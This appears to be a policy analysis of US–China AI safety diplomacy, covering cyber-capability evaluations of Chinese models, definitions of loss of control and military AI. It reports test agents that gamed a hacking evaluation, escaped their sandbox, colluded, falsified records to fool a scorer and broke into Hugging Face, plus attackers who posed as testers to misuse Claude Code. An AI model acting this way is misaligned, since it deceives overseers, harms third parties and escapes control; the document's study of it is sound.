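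The US and Chinese governments use similar language about biological risks in their own documents, but they only partly mean the same thing, because Chinese tests mostly look for forbidden text while Western tests look for uplift, meaning how much a model adds to someone's ability to make a biological weapon. The two countries have comparable controls on laboratories but not on models. Neither can check on the other. Both have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, but it has no inspectors. The US State Department has long questioned China's compliance, and China demands access to the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick.

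Rivalry over AI could deepen this suspicion. Nathan Paxton of NTI warns that if Americans seek supremacy in a technology they call potentially fatal to humanity, and shut China out of it, Chinese leaders may start to doubt American intentions on biological weapons as well.

Agreement on chemical weapons has a stronger basis. China and the United States both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lists controlled substances and provides for inspections of declared factories, so they share definitions and a working joint system of factory checks. None of this extends to AI, and evaluators have paid less attention to chemistry than to biology. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes a safeguards test for biology but none for chemistry, although the models that Kumar and colleagues tested gave away the most information on chemistry.

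### Cyber ability since Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that it would not release the model to the public. It gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems first. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point that led to new talks between Washington and Beijing. Chinese banks and power companies use much of the same software as American ones, so they were exposed to the same flaws. But Anthropic gave no Chinese institution access, and it turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for it.

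Defenders then needed to know how soon anyone could download a model with similar abilities. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched the best American models of four months earlier on single tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. On long attacks against a simulated company network, it was almost seven months behind.

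Cost also matters to criminals, and one long attack run would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 but about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is less capable on such attacks. UK AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will make the same large jump as Mythos Preview.

Two later evaluations cover newer Chinese models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of Moonshot's July model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* covers GLM-5.3, Z.ai's August model, with figures from Anthropic and the security research firm Irregular.

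| Chinese model | Test | Tester | Result | American comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Building attacks on a web browser's code, share of steps achieved | CAISI | 21% | Mythos Preview: 57% |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 32-step attack on a simulated company network | UK AISI and CAISI | Step 11 on average | Best US models: step 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Same 32-step attack | UK AISI and CAISI | Step 17 on average | Best US models: step 28.5 |
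| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Attacks on the browser's code that let the attacker run any program | UK AISI and CAISI | 0 of 41 | Best US models: 20 of 41 on average |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Working attacks on software flaws | Anthropic | 12% of attempts | Mythos: 14% |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Multi-stage attack scenarios completed at least once | Irregular | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a similar test |

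GLM-5.3 was almost as good as Mythos at exploiting individual flaws but far behind GPT-6 Astra on whole campaigns. To take over a network, an attacker has to plan, keep track of many machines and recover from mistakes, and Chinese models are still worse at this.

Models behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated cyberattack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way into the network. The simulation had no defenders, so a well-protected bank would be much harder to attack.

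Safeguards did little to stop any of these models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but none of the ten tasks that asked it to build an attack step by step. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting attacks, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks.

Chinese developers have since become more careful. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities, and that Z.ai alerted organisations to flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in Hong Kong in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would become strong enough to do real harm.

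Removing dangerous training data may not be enough. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that Moonshot removed such data, but its model still scored only a few points below Mythos 5 on an important benchmark.

The Chinese government also wants a legal ban on exporting some AI tools that could be used in attacks. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions to China's list of controlled technologies. Fourteen of them would be outright export bans, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), an analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Ding and Anderson report that the bans would cover AI tools able to attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or to threaten military targets. This would be a much firmer rule than anything China has on AI and biology. But it would apply only to exports, so a company could still build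 such a tool in China, including for the Chinese state.

### Accusations between the two states

Criminals and spies use the same software flaws, so a government that helps a company repair one protects the public but loses a possible way into foreign computers. Governments face no similar trade-off in stopping bioterrorists. China requires software makers to report new flaws to the industry ministry within two days, and American agencies have a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep secret.

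China's government also controls much of what becomes public. Z.ai used to publish a list of flaws that GLM-5.3 had identified, saying all of them were already public. It later removed the list and now promises to publish its findings through state databases, according to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*.

It is also hard to tell who counts as a non-state actor. In March 2025, American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a private Chinese company, with hacking on behalf of China's security agencies. A government's promise to act against private criminals means less if some of them work for that government.

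In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. The attackers posed as security testers, and Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. China's foreign ministry replied that it did not know the details and that China opposes hacking. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces others would need to check its conclusion.

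China has made accusations of its own. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps the country's official time. According to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), the China National Vulnerability Database warned in 2026 of what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model from internal use. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and the word usually implies that someone put it there on purpose.

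American politicians make similar claims about Chinese models. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that compares the spread of these models to that of Huawei's network equipment. It includes an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force.

Some of these suspicions will turn out to be wrong. Researchers found Alibaba's Qwen models contacting the company's servers without permission, which looked like spying. Follow-up research suggests this was probably an accident, Colville reports.

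### Protected infrastructure and a negative list

In September 2026, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, made one of the more specific Chinese proposals. Under the proposal, the two governments would identify categories of critical infrastructure to protect and explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber acts. Xiao lists both ideas under misuse by non-state actors, where agreement is easiest.

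China and the United States have tried before to limit hacking by agreement. In 2015 both endorsed a United Nations norm against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure through cyberattacks, and that year Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement on trade secrets. In 2024 they also reported that Chinese state hackers had hidden in the networks of American power, water and transport companies, which Beijing denied.

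These cases show why the wording of a list matters. A list that forbids only damage would not cover hackers who have hidden in a power company's network but not yet damaged anything. Forbidding their presence would require both intelligence services to stop doing something they probably already do.

Attributing an attack is even harder. Hackers have used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to the security company CrowdStrike. If investigators traced an attack on a hospital's computers to an agent running on a DeepSeek model, the model's origin would not help them identify the attacker, because anyone can download it. The attacker might be a criminal, a hired hacker or a foreign agency. The agent might also have escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, in which case there may be no attacker.

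When a company runs the model itself, its logs can help identify the user, as Anthropic's did. But Beijing has little reason to accept logs selected by an American company, and Washington would be just as wary of evidence from Alibaba.

Xiao is aware that a government with little time and little trust could mistake a malfunction for an attack and retaliate. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not deliberate.

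A list of prohibitions would work best if it described effects and left out who caused them. Under a rule that no AI agent may shut down a hospital, China would have to help stop an attack from its territory and look for the people behind it, but it would not have to admit responsibility. The United States would have the same duty to China. In the first hours, when a wrong answer is most dangerous, neither government would have to settle who was responsible. The rule would not deter a government that meant to attack and was ready to lie about it.

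Some American experts think even this is too early. MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to remain an exchange of technical practices and to leave red lines until the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust. A voluntary list limited to criminals, terrorists and accidents requires less trust than they seem to assume, because neither government has to give up any of its own operations.

The two governments describe cybercrime in the same terms and largely mean the same acts by them. Companies in both countries have begun to take comparable measures. American firms restrict access to their strongest cyber models, and Chinese firms weaken theirs before release. On attacks by states, both governments use the same language from 2015, but each accuses the other of ignoring it. Neither side can check the other's conduct in either area, and War on the Rocks points out that the September arrangements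 include no means of verification or enforcement.

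## The meaning of loss of control

Chinese and Western officials both use "loss of control" to describe the danger of an AI system doing damage without instructions. Police would have nobody to arrest in such a case, whereas they can, at least in principle, trace and arrest a hacker who uses AI. Officials on the two sides don't always have the same danger in mind when they use the term.

### Four fears under one name

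An AI may pursue its own goals and resist correction. For example, a model told to shut down might copy itself to another computer to continue its task.

A system may also fail in ways nobody predicted. If a faulty trading program sells a bank's shares in a few seconds, the bank has lost control of it, even though the program has no aims and doesn't resist anyone.

A technology may escape the state's political or legal authority. For example, a government may ban a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. If the model still works as its developer intended, only the government has lost control.

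Finally, people may gradually hand over their judgement to machines. Doctors who always accept a system's diagnosis will eventually lose the skill to question it, even if the system follows every instruction.

Each problem needs a different remedy. Engineers can catch many malfunctions with better testing, but testing helps less with an AI that behaves well only when it detects a test. Governments restore their legal authority with laws and inspectors. Where people have surrendered their judgement, the remedies are education and rules about which decisions people must make themselves. Two governments could therefore both promise to prevent loss of control and then take unrelated measures.

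### From "controllable" to "out of control" in Chinese policy

Chinese officials wrote about keeping technology "controllable" (可控, *kekong*) long before they wrote about losing control of AI. In older policy, "secure and controllable" equipment meant equipment the state could trust and foreign suppliers could not switch off or use for spying. In 2015, American business groups objected to Chinese banking rules that used the phrase, because they expected to lose sales to local competitors.

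In 2021 an expert committee on AI governance, set up under the science ministry, applied the word to the relationship between people and machines. It wrote that people must have the right to stop an AI system at any time, and asked developers to ensure that AI is "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). Xi used the same Chinese phrase in his Shanghai speech five years later.

"Loss of control" (失控, *shikong*) is a newer term in AI policy. In the 2024 version of its safety framework, TC260 listed among ethical risks that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize power from people. The 2025 version gave the idea much more prominence by including "prevent loss of control" (防范失控) as a principle.

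Xi used the term on 30 January 2026 at a Politburo study session on future industries, where he asked officials to prepare for new risks such as "technology out of control" (技术失控), breaches of ethics and misuse of data. He was discussing new industries in general, so his words would apply to a biotechnology experiment that went wrong as much as to an AI. CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) explains that outside experts lead such sessions, and that the topics can indicate what the leadership considers important. The party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, later printed the speech, and Huanqiu, the Chinese-language website of Global Times, republished it.

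In Shanghai in July, Xi applied the term to AI. According to the bilingual text of *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he said that as AI advances faster, governments must keep improving "measures to forestall loss of control" (防范失控的措施). He did not say who might lose control, or of what. He used the phrase in his closing remarks, not in the passage on risks, where he spoke of abuse, malicious use and human control.

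An essay in *Qiushi*, dated 15 July, two days before the speech, suggests one answer. Writing under a pen name that the journal uses for commentary, Wen Ping (2026) asks in *Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans* whether people will give up independent judgement and submit to an algorithm's output. The writer's deeper fear is that AI will decide who gets information, resources and opportunities, while ordinary people can neither understand nor question how it works. People would then lose their *zhutixing* (主体性), their standing as agents who direct their own lives.

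The writer borrows Marx's view that machines extend human powers and should not come to dominate people, and blames "Western instrumental rationalism" for treating efficiency as the measure of everything. The writer proposes laws, ethics reviews, clear responsibility for companies and better public understanding of AI as remedies. The essay never uses the word 失控 or discusses a model that refuses to shut down.

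Other Chinese writers share this concern. In *If AI Thinks for Us*, published in the overseas edition of People's Daily, Wang Meihua (2026) compares taking conclusions from AI to eating bread that someone else has chewed, which feeds people but does not build their strength. In *Toward a New Form of Spiritual Civilization Of Human-Machine Symbiosis*, Xiang (2026), a scholar at Wuhan University, warns of a "reversal of sovereignty" (主权反转), in which machines would come to rule people.

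The party's writers and its technical experts have stressed different dangers. TC260 wrote about models that copy themselves and deceive testers, while the essayists wrote about people becoming dependent on AI and losing their judgement. In a People's Daily interview (2026), the academic Zhu Konglin touched on both, saying that AI systems can produce outputs people cannot fully predict, and that AI must always serve people and never dominate them. Xi's speech is compatible with all of these views, so it is much more useful as a political signal than as a definition.

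### Western definitions and disagreements

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote under Yoshua Bengio's leadership, uses "loss of control" narrowly, for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The report classes loss of control as a kind of malfunction and discusses people's growing dependence on AI separately, as a risk to human autonomy.

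Bengio's group had drawn the boundary differently in its 2025 report. It distinguished active loss of control, in which an AI undermines human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people stop overseeing systems they trust or cannot follow. Wen Ping's fear would fit the passive kind.

Under the EU Code, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This is broader than the scientists' definition because it covers cases where people lose reliable control for a day and then recover it. The Code lists deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changed goals among the possible causes.

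Companies mostly look for abilities that would make control harder. In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind asked whether a model had enough stealth and awareness of its situation to undermine human control. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework set thresholds for AI that improves itself, but not for AI that replicates itself or undermines safeguards, which it treated as subjects for further research.

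Some Western authors reject this focus on AI that resists its developers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence without any AI rebelling, because companies and governments would need their work and consent less and less. Their concern is close to Wen Ping's, though they don't draw on Marx or Confucius. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect people to keep control by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access.

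Federico Cugurullo, an Italian geographer at Trinity College Dublin, objects to the term itself. In *The Obscure Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which a Chinese university journal published in translation, he calls uncontrollable AI a myth. He argues that a few powerful people control how AI develops without public participation, and that the response to this danger should be more democracy. His criticism applies at least as well to China, where citizens have little influence over the party's choices about AI.

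The sharpest disagreement is therefore within each side. A Western critic of dependence on machines may have more in common with a *Qiushi* essayist than with a London engineer who tests models for deception.

### Whether Chinese officials fear what Western scientists fear

Rebecca Arcesati, in the DigiChina forum, thinks 失控 ("loss of control") in Xi's speech probably refers to AI systems that misbehave. She sees a possible clue in his distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), since an inherent risk could come from a flaw in a model's design. But she argues that if the *Qiushi* essay reflects the leadership's thinking, the party is moving towards a wider idea of human control that includes human judgement and power. She contrasts this with the Western focus on superintelligence.

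Xiaomeng Lu says Xi now stresses safety because Beijing wants credibility abroad as its models catch up, though she leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. Her explanation concerns motive more than meaning. She could be right about the incentive and Arcesati about the meaning, since a government can adopt a foreign concern for diplomatic reasons without adopting the theory behind it.

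Some Chinese scholars see no real difference between the Chinese and Western meanings of loss of control. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* has six contributors, four of them at Chinese universities. It describes an AI that evades its creators, gathers resources, copies itself and gains power, and interprets the 2025 framework's principle as a response to that danger. It also says California's concern with models that evade their developers directly parallels TC260's. Xiao, at Tsinghua, groups frontier risks as the International AI Safety Report does, and expects the two governments to find common ground on the malfunction of advanced systems.

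These scholars' views are good evidence that people in China share the Western technical worry, but weaker evidence that the leadership does. The paper on frontier safety policies is partly an attempt to persuade Chinese regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks. Regulators would presumably already require them if they gave the principle the same meaning.

TC260's latest framework gives examples of models that resist shutdown, which shows that the institutions advising the regulator recognise this danger. Xi has not gone that far in his public statements.

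### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had succeeded. According to its technical report, OpenAI ran the agents in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet, and disabled some safeguards to measure their full ability. Most of what outsiders know about the next few days comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI, and two of its staff members produced the report with a researcher from Redwood Research.

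1. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. On 8 July agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and found traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages.
2. They turned the store into a message board. About 1,200 agents joined it and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.
3. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags. But they assumed, wrongly, that the scoring system would read their records and disqualify anyone who had not used the intended flaw.
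4. They looked for ways to falsify their records or tamper with the scoring. On 11 July about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.
5. Activity fell on 12 and 13 July as many of the agents' runs ended.

The agents entered through a malicious dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers run their code. They then stole credentials and moved into several internal systems, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company didn't yet know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July (*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, 2026).

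OpenAI controlled much of the evidence. It set the period that METR could examine and could remove confidential material from the published text. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It said the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

#### The same events under each meaning

The hardest question is whether the agents resisted control to pursue goals of their own. They evaded the barriers around them and joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. METR also found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated. But the falsified records were meant to fool an automated scorer, and the agents sought a high score because OpenAI had given them the test. OpenAI described their actions in a blog post as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and in its technical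 report as a byproduct of trying to solve those tasks.

Both descriptions are reasonable. Even an AI with an ordinary goal, such as passing a test, has a reason to get around any control that would stop it from achieving that goal. Researchers such as Stuart Russell have warned about this for years, and in their view the break-in was a mild early case of loss of control. Someone who reserves the term for AI that tries to survive or gain power would disagree.

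The break-in is easier to explain as a malfunction, because the tasks were faulty, the shared store was not designed to keep agents apart, and people missed the warnings. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that staff noticed agents communicating in May and cut off that route, but the agents kept finding others. It concludes that safeguards had failed and that rogue agents were not about to take over. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company failed to act on several signs. Yet Engadget mentions that when some agents objected on ethical grounds, others carried on in their place, so fixing one faulty agent would not have stopped the group.

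American law gave the government little control over any of this. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, complained that a corner store faces more safety bureaucracy than a company running thousands of agents. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of Congress, said he could not know whether the break-in was unprecedented, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. China's Interim Measures would not have covered a private test either.

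METR also relied on AI agents to find out what the rogue agents had done. Its three investigators had more records than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to agents that METR itself calls often unreliable. Its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said these AI analysts were "very credulous" and often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning. METR, a Western evaluator, came close to the problem that *Qiushi* described, although Wijk noticed it and said so.

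#### What governments would call it

| Text | Relevant wording | Whether the break-in fits |
|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum, June 2026 | People can monitor a system and correct it | OpenAI failed to monitor, but the memorandum covers only security agencies' AI |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Models must not break into computer systems in unintended ways | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Loss of control that causes death or injury; separately, some cases of deceiving the developer | Not as loss of control; possibly as deception |
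| EU Code of Practice | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Probably, for several days |
| TC260 framework, version 3.0 | A model left its test environment to raise its score | Yes |
| Xi's Shanghai speech | "Measures to forestall loss of control" | Unclear |

Washington and Beijing both have a text that covers the break-in. The White House accord classes it as unintended hacking, and TC260's framework warns that agents may do such things. Neither government would need to decide whether the agents had goals of their own. They would be less likely to agree on the lack of state supervision, which Chinese regulators could see as part of the failure but the Trump administration largely prefers.

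#### The Chinese model in the response

Xiao wrote that an open-source model from Z.ai helped contain the incident. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reported that Hugging Face used the model to detect the attack and understand its scope. Hugging Face's account supports only the claim about scope.

The company says its monitoring system, which uses AI to sort security alerts, spotted the attack, but does not name the model used. To analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, staff first tried leading models through their developers' online services. The services blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff therefore ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company.

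GLM-5.2 helped reconstruct what the agents had done and which credentials they had touched. Hugging Face lists conventional containment measures, such as closing the entry points, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials.

The episode is also weak evidence of US–China cooperation. Hugging Face does not mention any help from Z.ai's staff, and neither government played a part in its choice of model. But it shows that an open model can be useful to defenders for the same reason it worries evaluators, which is that the developer cannot refuse requests when the model runs on someone else's server.

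### Terms a joint rule would have to settle

A joint rule on loss of control needs to specify whose control it means. A rule that AI must be "always under human control" would permit a criminal to use an AI that obeys every order, because a human is in control. A rule requiring state control could cover a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party, even if its developer intended the criticism, and the United States could not accept that. A rule requiring control by the operator, the person or organisation running the system, would avoid both problems and still work for an open-weight model on a private server.

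The two governments would also need to decide how long a loss of control must last, and how serious its result must be, for an incident to count. The Hugging Face incident would not count under the scientists' definition because it ended too soon and was too easy to stop. If one government used that definition while the other counted any escape from a test, they would report different events and accuse each other of hiding some.

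They could leave out the AI's motives. Investigators with more than a thousand of the agents' records still had to infer why the agents acted, and a foreign government would have far less to go on. A usable rule would cover an AI system that:

- acts on outside computers or equipment without its operator's permission
- keeps running after its operator tries to stop it
- falsifies the records that people use to supervise it

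The break-in clearly meets the first condition and, on METR's evidence, partly meets the third. Either a rebellious AI or a badly designed one would meet the conditions. If a person ordered the break-in, it would count as misuse, which the governments can handle separately.

This wording would leave out people's gradual surrender of judgement to AI, which concerns Chinese writers and many Western ones. Nobody could say which day it happened or which company had to report it, so research and education would address it better than a rule about incidents. Beijing might see the narrower wording as a Western definition presented as neutral. Negotiators could respond by naming the loss of human judgement as a shared concern elsewhere in the text.

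The Chinese version would need particular care because 失控 can stand without a subject or an object. Drafters would have to add both so that officials in Beijing and Washington knew whose control over which system they had promised to protect.

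## Nuclear command, autonomous weapons and other military uses

A rule that leaves control with the operator does little to restrict military AI, because an army operates its own weapons and may choose to let them act alone. American and Chinese leaders have publicly affirmed one limit, that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Their statements on other military uses are vaguer, and the two governments define an unacceptable weapon very differently.

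### Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published this in their accounts of the meeting. They also called for prudence in developing military AI, without defining it. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, officials were meant to discuss military AI at the Geneva talks six months earlier but drifted into politics and trade.

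The Lima wording rules out a computer that launches missiles on its own. Soviet engineers considered such a system during the Cold War, but the one they built, Perimeter, kept a few officers in the launch process. But the Lima wording covers only the launch decision, which a president makes with the help of many other systems.

The most worrying omission from the Lima wording is early warning. Satellites and radars detect missile launches, and software helps separate real launches from false signals. In September 1983 a Soviet system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The Lima wording would allow a government to replace an officer in Petrov's role with an AI that passed warnings straight to the head of state. A person would still decide whether to fire, but might be relying on a false alarm.

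The wording also omits the search for targets. AI can go through satellite images much faster than human analysts and might learn to find the trucks that carry China's mobile missiles. If Chinese leaders thought their missiles had become easy to find, they might build more or plan to fire them sooner.

In planning, software could draw up the options from which a president chooses. In a 2024 paper, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of countries in simulated crises. The models tended to escalate and in rare cases chose nuclear strikes. Those models are now old, and a simulation is a poor guide to real war plans. Still, a president who sees only the options that a system offers does not fully control the decision.

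The United States, Britain and France had already made a broader commitment in 2022, to keep people in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. "Informing" would cover early warning and at least some planning. The difference matters more as China's forces change. The Pentagon believes China is moving towards launch on warning, in which a country fires back before incoming missiles land. Chinese leaders would then have only minutes to decide whether a warning was real.

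MacCarthy and Schonander call the Lima statement a mutual declaration that stopped short of a formal agreement. Each side had its own reasons for keeping people in charge, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. The diplomats negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement. A treaty would have needed to define human control and give each government some way to check the other's command system. The Lima statement does neither, and either government could change its policy without withdrawing from an agreement.

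The Lima agreement was possible for the same reason. It did not require either side to give up a weapon, and it needed no vote in the US Senate. Neither government asked for anything in return, which is fairly good evidence that they really agree on this narrow point.

The latest nuclear text adds little. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued a "peace declaration" in Shenzhen, in which they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China still refuses three-way talks on cutting arsenals because its own is much smaller. Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

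### Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi also met separately in Shenzhen that day. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, Bessent described a much wider understanding between them, but his descriptions of it don't all mean the same thing. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying, "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later said that nobody should launch a major operation without a person being involved.

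If a commander launches 500 drones that then choose their own targets, the operation satisfies Bessent's last version because a person launched it. It breaks his first version unless the commander's order counts as involvement in every later strike. He also didn't define "major". An air-defence battery firing at one aircraft looks like a minor action, but it would seem major if the aircraft turned out to be an airliner.

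A person can also be involved without having much influence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The batteries ran largely automatically, and their human crews had learned to trust the software and had very little time to overrule it.

The Chinese government has not confirmed any of Bessent's versions. Xinhua's Chinese readout includes only a general request from Xi that AI stay under human control, and in it Trump mentions superintelligence only as an area for more cooperation, along with farm products and energy. Xi had spoken in similarly general terms at the White House in September, according to Xinhua, about keeping AI technology under human control so that it serves progress.

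In 2024 Beijing was willing to publish a sentence about nuclear weapons when it agreed with one. The absence of a similar sentence in 2026 suggests that the Chinese side either understood the conversation more loosely than Bessent did or didn't want to be held to it, although one can argue that "always under human control" includes weapons and Xi had no need to mention them.

Trump's own remarks support the looser reading. *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026) reports that he told the American broadcaster NBC on 19 November that he and Xi both favoured at least some minimum limits on AI. Asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that a day later he told reporters they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and that he spoke to Fox News of "moderate regulations for safety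 purposes", without mentioning weapons in either remark.

Neither government put the understanding in writing after the talks or made it more precise in the following week. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither had explained how it would work.

On 30 September Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. This is compatible with Bessent's narrower versions of the understanding, because a human commander can launch autonomous weapons. Frudd also reports that Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgement in the armed forces. Congress has not passed them. If it did, the American half of the understanding would have a basis in law, which Bessent's remarks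 don't provide.

### China's definition of an unacceptable weapon

Most of the detailed argument about autonomous weapons has taken place at talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In a 2022 working paper for those talks, China divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which it said states should ban, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate.

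China listed five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. They are easiest to judge against a real type of weapon, such as the loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives onto it and explodes. Suppose one searches for tanks and attacks them without human approval, but its commander chooses the area and its crew can call it back while the radio link works.

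| Characteristic | China's description | The loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive charge, and the means, to kill | Has it |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Lacks it, since the crew can intervene |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started | Lacks it while the link works |
| Indiscriminate killing | Kills and maims whatever the conditions, situation or target | Lacks it, since it looks for tanks |
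| Evolution | Learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect | Lacks it, since its software is fixed |

The munition has one of the five characteristics. If the enemy jams its radio, the crew can no longer stop it, and it arguably has three. It still attacks only tanks and does not learn, so it remains outside the category.

China's paper doesn't say that a weapon must have all five characteristics, and it leaves the list open to additions. But one characteristic alone cannot be enough, because lethality is on the list and would make every bomb unacceptable. Together, the five describe a weapon that nobody can stop, that kills indiscriminately and that changes in ways its owner cannot foresee. No army would want such a weapon, because it would endanger the army's own soldiers as much as the enemy, so China would give up nothing by agreeing to ban it.

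China wrote that people must be able to suspend an acceptable autonomous weapon at any time and that the weapon must comply with the law of war. People cannot suspend the munition with a jammed radio, so it is neither acceptable nor unacceptable under China's definitions. Modern armies constantly jam radio links, so this is the gap that matters most on a battlefield.

The narrow definition is defensible as a starting point, because states can agree on the worst weapons first and add others later. China was also willing to use the word "ban" when the United States was not. However, in 2018 China supported banning only the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, not their development. Such weapons predate the current interest in AI. In the 1990s China bought the Harpy, an Israeli munition that finds and attacks radars on its own.

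### The American and European approaches

The United States prefers to regulate autonomous weapons through procedures rather than ban them. A Defense Department directive, last updated in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before the military fields them, but they can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

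Under the directive, the tank-hunting munition counts as autonomous, and the army may use it only after both reviews. The directive does not ban any weapon by name, and "appropriate" can mean different things in a desert and in a city. But the directive binds American forces, whereas China's working paper is a negotiating position, and China has published no comparable rule for its own forces.

The State Department tried to spread this approach through a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, first issued in February 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, promising to review the legality of military AI, test it, train the people who use it and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also included the broad formula on human control of nuclear weapons, but the November 2023 revision dropped it. This change made the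 declaration easier to sign but removed its most specific promise.

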